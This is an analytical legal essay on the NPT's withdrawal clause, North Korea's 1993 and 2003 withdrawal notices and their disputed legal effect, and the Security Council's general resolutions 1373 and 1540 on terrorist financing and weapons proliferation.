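Article X(1) lets a party leave when, in its own judgement, "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have put its country's supreme interests in danger. It must give all other parties and the Security Council three months' notice, including a statement of those events.

This wording excludes some reasons for leaving. A change of government is not an extraordinary event. A trade embargo or a border clash may do a country great harm, but neither is obviously connected to the spread of nuclear weapons. A neighbour's first nuclear test would easily qualify. Harder cases include a threat of attack from a state that already had nuclear weapons when the treaty opened for signature.

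The withdrawing state makes the first judgement, since it may leave if "it decides" that events have endangered its interests, and its notice must list the events "it regards" as having done so. Bunn and Timerbaev (2005), who helped negotiate the treaty for the United States and the Soviet Union respectively, argue in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* that the duty to give reasons to the Security Council and the other parties implies that they may assess those reasons. The United States told the treaty's 2005 review conference, one of a series held every five years, that withdrawal was a sovereign right. Bunn and Timerbaev reply that this contradicts the position Washington took when it negotiated the clause.

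Their argument shows that other governments may criticise a notice, but not what happens when they find the reasons inadequate, because Article X contains no procedure for rejecting a notice. The parties do not vote on it, and no court has automatic jurisdiction. The duty to perform treaties in good faith sets some limit, so a government that invented its extraordinary events would be abusing the clause. But that would be difficult to prove, and a government that sincerely exaggerated a danger would probably be within its rights.

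The Security Council receives the notice, but Article X gives it no power to approve or refuse a withdrawal. Any power to act comes from the Charter and depends on whether the withdrawal threatens the peace, not on whether the state's reasons are good. A state whose neighbour had just tested a bomb would have excellent reasons to leave, but its departure might still be dangerous enough for the Council to act. Withdrawal by a state with no nuclear industry would not threaten the peace, even if its reasons were weak.

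### Why the notice goes to the Council

Most of the NPT's exit clause came from the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Britain and the United States had drafted a longer exit clause for that treaty in 1962. Bunn and Timerbaev recount that it listed specific grounds for leaving, including another party's failure to keep its obligations and a nuclear explosion by an outside state that endangered the leaving party's security. The leaving party could also ask for a conference of all the parties to assess the situation. American negotiators needed a right of withdrawal to win the Senate's consent, because senators expected China to test a bomb outside the treaty, as it did in 1964.

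The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, preferred a general formula. He held that any country could set aside treaty duties that became contrary to its supreme interests, and he wanted no wording that might hint at China. The negotiators settled on "extraordinary events", a phrase vague enough for both sides. They also dropped the proposed conference, which would have been the only forum where other parties could test a state's reasons for leaving before it left.

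When Washington and Moscow drafted the NPT, they kept the 1963 formula and the three months' notice. They also required a withdrawing state to give its reasons and to notify the Security Council as well as the other parties.

Delegates at the Geneva disarmament talks disagreed about how free a party should be to leave the treaty. Egypt argued in 1966 that parties should not have absolute discretion to withdraw, and that withdrawal should depend on a violation of the treaty or on one state supplying nuclear weapons to another. Brazil wanted to add grounds for leaving but won little support. Bunn and Timerbaev cite Egypt's view as evidence that most delegations favoured a demanding clause. They may be right, but the final text contains no list of grounds for withdrawal.

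In February 1968 Brazil also asked why the Council should receive the notice at all. Its delegate objected that the Charter gave the Council the task of keeping the peace, not of "participating in the mechanism of withdrawal from any treaty". The American delegate answered that the Council ought to discuss a situation that could affect international peace. On 12 March the Soviet delegate replied that the other parties should hear the reasons from the departing state itself, and that direct notice from that state would help the Council do its job.

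Both superpowers said Article X would give the Security Council information and time to use powers it already had. Neither claimed that states would need the Council's permission to withdraw. Bunn and Timerbaev conclude that the Council could delay or prevent a withdrawal, or attach conditions to it. That is a fair account of its powers under Chapter VII, but using them takes nine votes and no veto. The powers and the voting rule would be the same if Article X had never mentioned the Council.

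### From accession to the first notice, 1985–1993

North Korea's nuclear programme began before it joined the treaty. The Soviet Union agreed in 1959 to supply a research reactor, and by the 1980s North Korea was mining its own uranium and building reactors to its own design. According to the International Peace Institute's *North Korea and the NPT*, North Korea joined in 1985 at Moscow's urging, apparently because the Soviet Union would supply two more reactors only if it did. North Korea's state news agency, KCNA (2003), later said the country had joined to remove the American nuclear threat and solve its energy problem. KCNA published this account twelve days after the withdrawal announcement, so it is partly self-justification, though the point about energy fits the Soviet offer.

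The NPT allows a new party eighteen months to bring a safeguards agreement into force, but North Korea took more than six years. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, told the Security Council that the agreement came into force on 10 April 1992 and that North Korea submitted its first inventory on 4 May (IAEA, 1993). The country declared a small quantity of plutonium, which it said it had separated from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990.

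The samples inspectors took did not match North Korea's declaration. The composition of the stored waste suggested undeclared plutonium, while the declared plutonium suggested waste that inspectors had not seen. The analysis also suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, though it reported doing so only once. Blix compared the declared plutonium and the declared waste to two gloves from different pairs. He could not tell whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

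Nuclear waste is much harder to hide than plutonium, because separating one kilogram of plutonium leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. Satellite pictures from another government showed two likely waste stores at the Yongbyon nuclear centre. Landscaping now hid the lower storey of one building. At the other site, workers had covered the ground with earth, erased the road and planted trees. North Korea said both sites were military and had nothing to do with its nuclear work.

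After informal requests failed, the IAEA formally asked on 9 February 1993 for a special inspection, a visit beyond the sites a state has declared. Its safeguards agreement with North Korea allowed this, but the agency had never used the power to inspect an undeclared site. North Korea refused. On 25 February the agency's Board of Governors, made up of member governments, agreed without a vote to call for access. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT.

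North Korea gave two reasons for its decision to withdraw. It objected to Team Spirit, a joint military exercise that the United States and South Korea were then holding, and it considered the inspectors who had asked for the visit biased. Bunn and Timerbaev find neither reason adequate. The two allies had held such exercises many times without provoking a withdrawal, and the United States had removed its nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991. The complaint about inspectors is closer to the treaty's subject, but North Korea had already agreed to allow the access they requested, so the request is hard to count as an extraordinary event.

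Blix replied that the safeguards agreement stayed in force until the withdrawal took effect, so North Korea still had to accept inspections in the meantime. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance with the agreement and reported the matter to the Security Council under the agency's statute.

### Resolution 825 and the suspended notice

The Council responded on 11 May 1993 with resolution 825, which thirteen members supported while China and Pakistan abstained. The resolution "calls upon" North Korea to reconsider its announcement, honour its obligations under the treaty and comply with its safeguards agreement. The Council "decides" only to keep the matter under review and consider further action if necessary.

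The Council made no finding under Article 39 and did not cite Chapter VII. Nor did it remind members of their duties under Article 25, which had helped make "calls upon" binding in the Namibia case. The resolution was therefore advice. It had little legal effect because North Korea was still a party and already had to do everything the Council asked except reconsider withdrawing. An order to stay in the treaty, or to admit inspectors even if it left, would have created a duty that continued after its withdrawal.

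Bunn and Timerbaev attribute the weakness to China, which would not agree to compel North Korea and wanted the United States to negotiate with it. They add that the permanent members never published their discussions, so this account rests partly on inference. American and North Korean diplomats began talks, and in a joint statement with the United States on 11 June 1993, North Korea announced that it had decided to "suspend" its withdrawal for as long as it considered necessary. The three-month notice period, which began on 12 March, would have ended the next day.

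The crisis resumed the next year, when North Korea unloaded spent fuel from its main reactor without the inspectors the IAEA had demanded, destroying evidence about its earlier plutonium production. On 13 June 1994 it also left the agency. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2013), the agency held that this did not affect the safeguards agreement, a separate treaty that remained in force as long as North Korea belonged to the NPT. North Korea maintained that it was in a special situation and no longer had to admit inspectors under that agreement.

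In October 1994 the two governments concluded the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors less suited to making weapons material. Inspectors verified the freeze, and the International Peace Institute credits it with stopping plutonium production until 2002. The inspectors never managed to verify the 1992 inventory, so North Korea's original breach remained unresolved for the whole period.

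### The second notice

In October 2002 American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme, a second route to a bomb. North Korea later denied the admission. The fuel shipments stopped, and between 22 and 24 December North Korea cut the agency's seals and disabled its cameras at the reactor, the spent fuel pond and the plutonium plant, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities*. It ordered the inspectors out on 27 December and they left on the 31st.

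The IAEA's Board demanded compliance on 6 January 2003, and North Korea announced its withdrawal four days later. In its statement, reproduced in KCNA's *Text of North Korea's Statement on NPT Withdrawal* (2003), the government blamed a "vicious hostile policy" by the United States, accused Washington of instigating the Board's resolution and described the agency as a tool of that policy. The version in the Acronym Institute's *North Korea Announces Withdrawal from NPT, January 10* includes the declaration that "we can no longer remain bound to the NPT". In its letter to the parties, the government complained that President George W. Bush had named North Korea as part of an "axis of evil" and that the country was a target for pre-emptive attack. It denied that it intended to make nuclear weapons.

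The letter reached the Council's president, the French ambassador Jean-Marc de La Sablière, on the morning of 10 January. He passed it to the other members and expected consultations the following week, according to UN News' *Security Council notified of DPR of Korea's withdrawal from nuclear arms accord* (2003). North Korea said its withdrawal would take effect the next day. It also claimed that leaving the NPT freed it from its safeguards agreement, as Kirgis noted two weeks later in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (2003).

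### One day or three months

North Korea counts the two notices as one. By its count, the three-month period began on 12 March 1993, stopped on 11 June with one day left, resumed on 10 January 2003 and expired on 11 January. The other view is that the 1993 notice had lapsed and the letter of 10 January was a new notice, so the three months ended on 10 April 2003.

The case against North Korea's position is much stronger than the case for it. North Korea can say that it only suspended its first notice, and that the United States agreed to a joint statement containing that word. But Article X does not provide for suspending a notice, and the Vienna Convention mentions only revoking one before it takes effect. If a party could suspend its notice with a day left and resume it ten years later, any state could give notice once and then keep the option of leaving a day after resuming it. The Security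 Council would lose the time to consult and negotiate that the three months were meant to provide. North Korea had also agreed in 1994 to remain a party, as du Preez and Potter (2003) point out in *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT*, and that commitment is hard to reconcile with a notice still waiting to expire.

Bunn and Timerbaev see a further difficulty with the one-day calculation. If North Korea was completing its 1993 notice, it had to rely on the reasons it gave then, and a ten-year-old military exercise could hardly justify leaving in 2003. The complaint about pre-emptive attack was new and more closely related to nuclear weapons, but to rely on it, North Korea needed to give new notice and wait three months.

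The IAEA acted on the longer calculation. On 12 February its Board voted 31 to 0, with Russia and Cuba abstaining, to declare North Korea in further non-compliance with its safeguards agreement and refer the matter to the Council. Disarmament Diplomacy's *No Breakthrough in North Korean Nuclear Crisis* (2003) quotes Mohamed ElBaradei, Blix's successor, telling the Board that the agreement "remains binding and in force". That could be true in February only if North Korea had not left the NPT on 11 January. He did not suggest that the agreement would remain in force after 10 April.

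### Three months in which the Council did nothing

Under the longer calculation, the Council had until 10 April to act while North Korea was still a party. The secretary-general forwarded the agency's findings on 14 February, as the United Nations' *Identical letters, 14 Feb. 2003, from the Secretary-General* (2003) show. On 19 February the Council met briefly and sent the matter to a group of experts from its fifteen members. One diplomat told Reuters that they would study the case because they had never seen one like it.

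China and Russia did not want the Council involved. Russia had abstained in the IAEA vote because it thought a referral premature, and both governments wanted direct talks between Washington and Pyongyang. On 26 February an American official said North Korea had restarted its reactor. On 6 April North Korea declared that its withdrawal had already taken effect, called the argument about a later effective date meaningless and warned that any Council discussion would be "a prelude to war".

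The United States wanted a public statement criticising North Korea, but China, with strong Russian support, blocked it when the permanent members met on 8 April. RFE/RL reported that China and Russia feared escalation. The Council met in private the next day, and its president told reporters that the members were concerned and would follow developments. The United States does not seem to have pressed for more than a statement. Its officials had said in February that sanctions were not an issue at the time, and its ambassador called the meeting an acceptable outcome.

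The invasion of Iraq, which had begun three weeks earlier, had divided the Council and given North Korea a new argument for weapons. Du Preez and Potter add that Pakistan, a severe critic of the treaty it had refused to join, then had a seat on the Council, and that reports linked it to North Korea's uranium programme. They also think North Korea's threat to treat sanctions as a declaration of war influenced the members. China's veto alone would have been enough to stop an order.

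Three months was therefore enough time for the Council to consider a withdrawal but not to change a permanent member's mind. A longer notice period might have helped diplomats, but China would still have had its veto.

### Did North Korea leave?

The simplest answer is that North Korea's withdrawal took effect on 10 April 2003. Du Preez and Potter described this in April 2003 as the generally held view. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies repeated the phrase in its 2013 inventory, but that is weak evidence of a continuing consensus because the centre had published both. The legal argument is stronger. North Korea had plainly declared that it was leaving, had notified everyone Article X required, and had in fact waited three months, whatever date it claimed. Even Bunn and Timerbaev, who think the notice was inadequate, concede that the objection to its length had lost most of its force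 by 2005.

Their own objection concerns North Korea's reasons. If the events were not extraordinary, or had nothing to do with the treaty's subject, North Korea never met the condition for withdrawing, and its notice was defective however long it waited. This argument has some support in the text, because a state may withdraw only if it decides that events of a certain kind have occurred. The argument is weakened by the fact that the state itself makes that decision. The 2003 complaint, about the threat of a pre-emptive attack by a nuclear power, is also harder to dismiss than the complaints of 1993. Six months before the second notice, the United States had left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty under a clause with the same test of extraordinary events. Bunn and Timerbaev distinguish the two cases, because that treaty had only two parties and did not require notice to the Council. Even so,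 the American withdrawal made it awkward for Washington to insist that others should judge a state's supreme interests.

Article X does not make compliance a condition of withdrawal. This weakens another argument against North Korea's withdrawal, that a state in breach cannot use the exit clause to escape the consequences. North Korea was violating its safeguards agreement when it gave notice in 1993 and again in 2003, and the argument draws on the familiar legal principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. But the Vienna Convention also suggests that states did not intend a general bar on withdrawal by a state in breach. Article 62 of the Convention prevents a state from relying on changed circumstances that its own breach caused, while Article 54, on withdrawal under a treaty's own terms, has no such restriction. Accepting the argument would also do little in practice, since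 it would keep in the treaty a state that refused to comply with it.

The most convincing view is that North Korea left the NPT on 10 April 2003. The argument that its reasons for withdrawing were inadequate is respectable, but it needs a judge to decide it, and neither the treaty nor any state provided one.

### What official bodies have said

The treaty's depositaries, the governments that keep its official records, are the United States, Russia and the United Kingdom. They commented on the 1993 notice in a joint statement of 1 April 1993, reproduced in the Conference on Disarmament's *Letter dated 2 April 1993 addressed to the Secretary-General* (1993). They said that they "question whether" North Korea's reasons were extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject. They recalled that they had given North Korea security assurances as a party without nuclear weapons, which weakened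 its claim to be in danger. They also urged it to retract its announcement, which they would hardly have needed to do if they had thought the announcement void.

That statement does not cover the second notice, which gave different reasons. According to du Preez and Potter, by April 2003 the depositaries had issued no statement on whether North Korea would cease to be a party. Their silence proves little either way, because a depositary receives and circulates notices but has no authority to decide whether they are valid.

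Other governments disagreed about whether North Korea had left the treaty. The heads of the non-aligned states that belonged to the NPT met in Kuala Lumpur in February 2003 and "noted the withdrawal". Disarmament Diplomacy reports that North Korea's delegation had persuaded them to drop an appeal to reverse it. Japan said on 10 April that it saw no international consensus that North Korea had withdrawn. Two years later the leaders of the Group of Eight industrial powers called on North Korea to return to "full compliance with the NPT", which implies that North Korea was still a party.

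The review conferences have been careful not to decide whether North Korea is still a party. At the 2005 conference, which North Korea did not attend, the chair held the country's nameplate aside, so that it was neither seated nor struck off. That conference reached no agreed conclusions on any matter of substance. The 2010 conference agreed on a text urging North Korea to "return" to the treaty at an early date. The word fits a state that has left, but it could also apply to a party that has stopped performing its duties. The conferences of 2015 and 2022 adopted no final document.

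The International Peace Institute found in 2010 that UN documents still listed North Korea among the parties to the treaty, with a note that the "status of the membership of the DPRK [North Korea] is uncertain". Resolution 1718, which the Security Council adopted after the first nuclear test in 2006, demanded that North Korea retract its announcement of withdrawal and return to the treaty, wording that is consistent with either view of whether it had left.

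Claims that the UN rejects the withdrawal are therefore overstated. Several governments have refused to recognise it, and the UN has kept North Korea on a list with a warning. The Security Council and the review conferences have asked North Korea to change course without ruling on whether its notice was valid.

The treaty's parties had good reasons not to rule on whether North Korea had withdrawn. As the International Peace Institute explains, if North Korea resumes its obligations, the parties may prefer to have no official withdrawal on record as a precedent. Accepting the withdrawal would also force them either to tolerate it, which would suggest that a state may prepare a weapons programme inside the treaty and then leave, or to punish North Korea for using a right that Article X affirms. And it would create a new kind of state, one that had promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and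 was then free to have them. But leaving North Korea's status unclear lets it bargain over its return. In a joint statement of September 2005 with the United States and four neighbouring powers, it agreed to return to the treaty, and that promise became part of the bargaining over reactors and security guarantees.

### What the withdrawal ended

If North Korea left the NPT in April 2003, the IAEA lost its right of access on the same day, because safeguards agreements of the type North Korea had signed last only while the state is a party to the treaty. The inspectors had been gone since December 2002, so the withdrawal ended a legal right that North Korea was already ignoring. A 1977 agreement covered the Soviet-supplied research reactor. The agency's standard terms suspend such agreements while the wider one is in force, so the 1977 agreement arguably revived when the wider one ended. But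 it did not cover the reactor and plant that produced North Korea's plutonium, which North Korea had built itself.

Withdrawal also released North Korea from its promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Any weapon it made before 10 April 2003, when the withdrawal took effect, would have breached the treaty. Its October 2006 test did not, though the plutonium may have come partly from spent fuel that the reactor produced while the treaty still applied.

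Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, North Korea remained responsible for the breaches it had committed as a party, including the incomplete inventory, the refusal of the special inspection, the broken seals and the expulsion of the inspectors. All of these came before the earliest possible date of its withdrawal. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies also lists North Korea as having violated Article II, the promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. The IAEA established only that North Korea had broken its safeguards agreement and that inspectors could not rule out the diversion of material to weapons. This did not prove that North Korea had built a weapon by then.

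North Korea's responsibility for earlier treaty violations survived its withdrawal, so other states could still demand that it account for its past production. But they could not send anyone to check the account, and no court had jurisdiction to order North Korea to comply. Several governments later proposed that a withdrawing state at least keep its peaceful nuclear facilities under inspection. A rule limited to foreign supplies would have covered little in North Korea, which had learned to mine its own uranium and build its own reactors.

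### The statement of May 2026

North Korea restated its position during the treaty's eleventh review conference at UN headquarters. In a statement dated 6 May, its ambassador to the UN, Kim Song, said that North Korea "is not bound by the NPT in any case" (Bernama, *N. Korea Not Bound by NPT Under Any Circumstances*, 2026). He called any attempt to force treaty obligations on it a "wanton violation" of the treaty's spirit, and said its status as a nuclear-armed state rested on its constitution and its law on nuclear forces.

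He did not rely on the 1993 notice or the missing day, at least as the report summarises him. The appeal to domestic law adds nothing to the case for withdrawal, because under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention a state cannot use its own law to justify breaking a treaty that binds it. If North Korea is free of the NPT, that is because it left in 2003. The statement also concerns only the treaty. North Korea is still a member of the UN, and leaving the NPT did not release it from the Charter or from the Council's power to bind it.

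## The Council writes rules for every state, 2001–2004

The Council could bind India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea as UN members, but in the cases so far it either gave orders to a named state or gave none. In September 2001 and April 2004 it adopted two general resolutions, which set lasting rules for all states instead of responding to one state or crisis. Lawyers often call such resolutions legislative, and some think the Council has no right to adopt them.

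### Terrorist financing, September 2001

The Council adopted resolution 1373 unanimously on 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1373 (2001)* (2001), adopted under Chapter VII, requires all states to prevent and suppress the financing of terrorist acts and make it a crime to provide or collect money for them. It also requires states to freeze terrorists' funds, deny them refuge and bring them to trial. The Council set up a committee to monitor progress and called on every state to report to the committee within 90 days, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001).

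Much of this came from the convention against terrorist financing that the General Assembly had adopted in December 1999. The convention needed 22 ratifications to come into force, and by September 2001 it had only four. The Council made its central duties binding on all 189 UN members at once, but only "called upon" them to join the convention itself. It also left out the convention's definition of the acts that nobody may finance, so each government decided for itself whom to treat as a terrorist.

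During the 1990s the Council used its powers in inventive ways, administering territories, creating war crimes tribunals, drawing borders and settling compensation claims. Marschik (2005), in *The Security Council as World Legislator*, argues that until 2001 it did so only to restore order in a particular conflict in a particular place. Resolution 1373 created duties that were "general and abstract", meaning that they apply to every state and cover an open-ended class of future cases. Angola's delegate later told the Council that it had taken an unprecedented step by bringing into force legislation binding all states.

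The duties in resolution 1373 also have no end date. Sanctions against a state normally come with demands that the target can meet, as Libya eventually did, but complying with the ban on financing terrorism does not end it. Only another Council decision could repeal these duties, and any permanent member could veto it, so the veto makes general resolutions hard to repeal as well as hard to adopt.

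### What resolution 1540 requires

Resolution 1540, of 28 April 2004, applied the same method to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Its preamble affirms that the proliferation of these weapons and their means of delivery is a threat to international peace and security. Unlike in 1998, the Council acted under Chapter VII. It identified a kind of activity as the threat and named no state as the source.

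Under paragraph 1, all states must refrain from giving any form of support to non-state actors that try to develop, acquire, make, possess, transport, transfer or use such weapons. A footnote defines a non-state actor as an individual or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. The definition therefore excludes a scientist doing his job in a government weapons laboratory but covers one who sells the laboratory's designs for his own profit, which is how Pakistan had described A. Q. Khan less than three months earlier. Without naming Pakistan, India's ambassador, V. K. Nambiar, objected in the debate before the vote that states cannot escape accountability by blaming proliferation on private enterprise.

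Paragraph 2 requires states to pass and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from doing any of these things, and from attempting, assisting or financing them. Each state adopts the laws under its own procedures, but they must be "appropriate" and "effective". Switzerland complained that these words were too imprecise. The vague wording made the duty easier to accept, but it also makes a breach hard to prove unless a state has passed no law at all.

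Paragraph 3 requires four kinds of permanent domestic controls. States must account for and secure the items, protect them physically, police their borders against trafficking, and control exports, including the items' transit, financing and final use. The Council did not list the items. It defined "related materials" as those that relevant treaties and arrangements cover or that states have put on their own control lists, and paragraph 6 only recognises that such lists are useful. South Africa, which regulated specified items at home, warned that governments would produce many conflicting lists and that the duty could extend to hospitals, universities and veterinary clinics.

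Paragraph 3 is broader than the rest of the resolution because it concerns proliferation in general and does not mention non-state actors. Export controls must therefore also cover sales to governments. Brazil had wanted to avoid the word "non-proliferation" because of this kind of breadth, while Spain, a sponsor, defended it because states can also spread weapons. Read naturally, the duty to account for and secure material also covers military stocks, so Pakistan has to guard its warheads as well as its civilian reactors, though the resolution gives nobody the right to check that it does.

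Paragraph 4 set up a committee of all fifteen Council members for no more than two years. The Council "decides" to create it but "calls upon" states to send it a first report within six months. The duty to report is therefore less certain than the duty to legislate, although the Namibia test, which looks at the whole context, gives it some support. The committee can collect reports and match states that need help with states that offer it, but it cannot inspect anything. Because it works by consensus, any member can stop it from criticising a state.

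Paragraph 5 bars any reading of the resolution that would conflict with or alter the rights and obligations of parties to the NPT, the Chemical Weapons Convention or the Biological Weapons Convention, or change the responsibilities of the IAEA or the agency that oversees the chemical treaty. The Council needed this clause because under Article 103 its orders would otherwise have prevailed over those treaties. The clause protects only parties, so India, Pakistan and Israel, which had not joined the NPT, were protected instead by what the Council left out of the binding paragraphs.

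In the remaining paragraphs, the Council "calls upon" states, rather than ordering them, to promote the treaties to which they are parties, talk to each other and cooperate against trafficking. It also says it intends to take further decisions if needed. The resolution contains no sanctions, and Britain told the Council that any enforcement action would require a new decision.

### Bargaining over the text

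US President George W. Bush asked for the resolution in a speech to the General Assembly in September 2003. The five permanent members then negotiated a draft among themselves for about half a year before the ten elected members saw it. Datan (2005) writes in *Security Council Resolution 1540* that the draft began as an initiative mainly to counter proliferation and became a narrower code of conduct that the five could agree on. The other governments began to amend it only after that.

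Canada, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa, Sweden and Switzerland requested a public debate, which took place on 22 April, six days before the vote. More than a quarter of the UN's members asked to speak. The UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004) shows wide agreement that existing treaties did too little to keep such weapons from terrorists, but disagreement about whether the Council should fill the gap.

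India was not a Council member and had no vote. Nambiar said that India accepted the need for speed, and he presented the draft as a continuation of India's own General Assembly resolutions on terrorists and weapons of mass destruction. But he objected to the Council both defining the rules and monitoring compliance, and asked who would "monitor the monitors". The day before the vote, he wrote in his *Letter dated 27 April 2004 from the Permanent Representative of India* (2004) that India could not accept obligations arising from treaties it had not signed or ratified. It would also refuse outside standards, "whatever their source", on matters within its parliament's jurisdiction if they conflicted with its constitution, national interests or sovereignty.

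India's refusal to accept duties from treaties it had not signed follows from the third-party rule, and the sponsors had already conceded the point. Its refusal to accept outside standards has a much weaker legal basis. India had agreed in Article 25 to carry out Council decisions, and a member cannot exempt itself from one by letter. India's best legal argument is that Article 2(7) of the Charter protects domestic jurisdiction. The article makes an exception for enforcement measures, but this arguably did not apply because the sponsors had insisted that the draft was not about enforcement. The counterargument is that a subject the Council has found to threaten international peace is no longer essentially domestic. Nambiar did not develop the Article 2(7) argument in the letter, and he said that India generally supported the draft.

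Pakistan was an elected member of the Council, and on 22 April its ambassador, Munir Akram, objected to nearly every part of the text. He questioned the Council's right to prescribe legislation and denied that terrorists were likely to acquire nuclear weapons soon enough to pose a threat to the peace under Article 39. He feared that a phrase in the preamble about combating threats "by all means" could serve as an excuse for force. He also expected the committee to harass governments and ask why they had not joined the NPT.

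Six days later Akram voted in favour, and the resolution passed by fifteen votes to none. In the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004), the record of the vote, he described the changes that had let Pakistan support it. The table compares several of these changes with what other governments had wanted.

| Subject | What the sponsors changed or agreed | Who had wanted something else |
|---|---|---|
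| Treaties | Support for treaties became a matter for the parties to them | The European Union, which wanted every state to promote universal membership |
| Binding paragraphs | The five paragraphs opening with "decides" now stand together, so that the rest read as advice | Brazil, which wanted no reference to Chapter VII |
| Past conduct | "Henceforth" in the preamble, which Pakistan took to exclude earlier events | Nobody objected openly |
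| Committee | Up to two years, instead of six months | Egypt and Nigeria, which wanted the whole resolution to be temporary |
| Interdiction of shipments | Deleted at China's request | The United States, which still urged states to join its own interdiction initiative |
| Disarmament | A mention in the preamble | Germany, South Africa and many others, which wanted a binding or more prominent reference |

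Several of these changes mattered in practice to Pakistan. Because of the word "henceforth", the resolution did not apply to the Khan network's earlier sales. Akram had asked for the "decides" paragraphs to be grouped together, and this grouping makes it hard to argue that the appeals on treaties are binding. Germany and Pakistan had opposite aims, but the longer committee term satisfied both, because Germany saw two years as long enough for serious work and Pakistan saw them as a fixed limit.

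The sponsors revised the draft three times, although they did not need Pakistan's vote. The five permanent members and the three elected sponsors already made up eight of the nine votes required. A resolution that tells parliaments what to enact depends on governments being willing to carry it out, and a narrow majority would have given reluctant governments an excuse not to. The Philippine delegate argued from fairness, telling the Council that "those who are bound should be heard".

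### What the holdouts accepted

Akram voted for resolution 1540 and in the same speech told the Council that Pakistan would accept no demand for access to its nuclear assets, "much less inspections", and would go on developing its nuclear and missile forces. The resolution did not require otherwise, as its sponsors had promised, so nobody on the Council replied that it did. The United States said on 22 April that the text would not force states to adopt treaties they had not joined, and France said much the same.

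Israel also supported the draft. Its delegate described his government's recently adopted export controls on dual-use goods and proposed four wording changes, none of which appears in the final text. He did not object to the Council's right to legislate. Unlike in 1981, the Council was not asking Israel to accept safeguards at Dimona.

Iran, an NPT party, objected on 22 April that the draft did not require states outside the treaties to join them. After the vote, Spain's delegate acknowledged that the resolution would not make states with such weapons disarm faster or make "those outside the treaties" accede to them. The permanent members shared the holdouts' interest in this limit, because a general rule against possessing nuclear weapons would have applied to them as well. The Council could have exempted them only by writing the NPT's distinction between the five and everyone else into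 an order to the whole UN, which India and Pakistan would have rejected.

New Zealand's delegate valued resolution 1540 because it would also restrain states that had deliberately stayed outside the major treaties, a gap he thought the Council could begin to fill. He was right about exports and security. Before April 2004, India, Pakistan and Israel had no general treaty duty to control exports of nuclear material or to outlaw private nuclear trafficking. The resolution imposed both duties on them, and no later government can withdraw from it by giving three months' notice.

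The negotiation is good evidence that holdouts will accept a Council rule that leaves their own programmes alone. It is weaker evidence of how they would respond to an order to disarm, because the Council never tried to impose one. Their statements suggest that they would refuse. The resolution that heads of government adopted at a 2009 Council meeting on nuclear weapons again only called upon states outside the NPT to join it. Governments that want a similar resolution for AI would face the same choice between a rule on private actors and a rule on states.

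### Whether the Council may legislate

On the day of the vote, Spain's delegate said the Council was "legislating for the entire international community" and was glad it had done so by consensus. Akram said the Council "cannot legislate for the world" but voted for the text. Lawyers had already been arguing for two years about whether the Council could legislate.

Paul Szasz, a former UN lawyer, welcomed resolution 1373 in *The Security Council Starts Legislating* (2002). He argued that the Council had for the first time made new binding rules of international law that were not tied to a particular dispute or limited in time. Treaties that make such rules take years and never reach every state. Szasz thought the new power would benefit the world if the Council used it sparingly.

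Matthew Happold argued in *Security Council Resolution 1373 and the Constitution of the United Nations* (2003) that the Council had exceeded its powers. He read "threat to the peace" in Article 39 as meaning a specific situation, which the Council then tries to put right. In his view, a rule that covers a whole type of conduct indefinitely, with no specific situation to resolve, is a law, and the Charter gives no UN body the power to make laws for states. The drafters gave the General Assembly, where every member has a vote, only the power to study and recommend the development of international law. It would be odd if they had given the Council, which then had eleven members, a much greater power without saying so.

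Talmon (2005), in *The Security Council as World Legislature*, accepts that the Council may legislate, within limits. Its rules must serve the maintenance of international peace, which excludes most subjects a national parliament could take up, and they must be necessary and proportionate to the threat. In his view, the Council also needs the general support of UN members, because they have to carry out the rules. The revisions to resolution 1540 helped justify it on that test.

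The text of the Charter supports Talmon more than Happold. Article 39 refers to "any threat to the peace" and does not require the threat to be in a particular place. Article 41 gives examples of measures without limiting the Council to them, as the appeals judges of the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal held in 1995 when they rejected the claim that the Council could not create a court. Happold argues more convincingly from the Charter's structure that if the Council can declare any general danger a threat and then write permanent rules about it, the requirement of a threat hardly limits the Council.

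Many governments tried to avoid the choice by calling the resolution exceptional. Algeria's delegate told the Council on 22 April that the Charter gives it no mandate to legislate, but that it could act exceptionally because the threat was serious and no binding rules existed. Switzerland, South Korea, Jordan and Singapore also relied on urgency, and Singapore's delegate said that treaty negotiations could take years. This argument is legally unsatisfying because an emergency cannot give the Council a power that the Charter does not, and the Council may use any power the Charter does give it in calmer times too. Urgency makes more sense as a reason for the Council to use the power rarely.

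Events support the claim that the Council could act faster than treaty negotiators. Governments had been negotiating a convention on nuclear terrorism in the General Assembly since 1998, but they adopted it only in April 2005, a year after resolution 1540, and it came into force in 2007. Roughly 120 states have since joined, while resolution 1540 bound 191 members on the day of the vote. Still, the convention contradicts the idea that only the Council could act, and some governments had asked for a treaty to follow the resolution. Malaysia, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement of mainly developing countries, wanted the Council's text to be the basis for a negotiated treaty, according to the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting (Resumption 1)* (2004). The convention did not replace the resolution, which still applies in full.

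The most serious objection concerns who writes the rules. Akram pointed out that the Council could not enforce the disarmament duties of five of its members, because those five hold vetoes. Britain's delegate answered that the binding duties apply "without favour" to all members, including the permanent ones. That is formally correct, but a permanent member that broke the resolution could veto any decision to enforce it. The sponsors answered the complaint about representation by consulting widely. The consulted governments could propose amendments, but unlike treaty negotiators, they could not refuse to be bound by the result.

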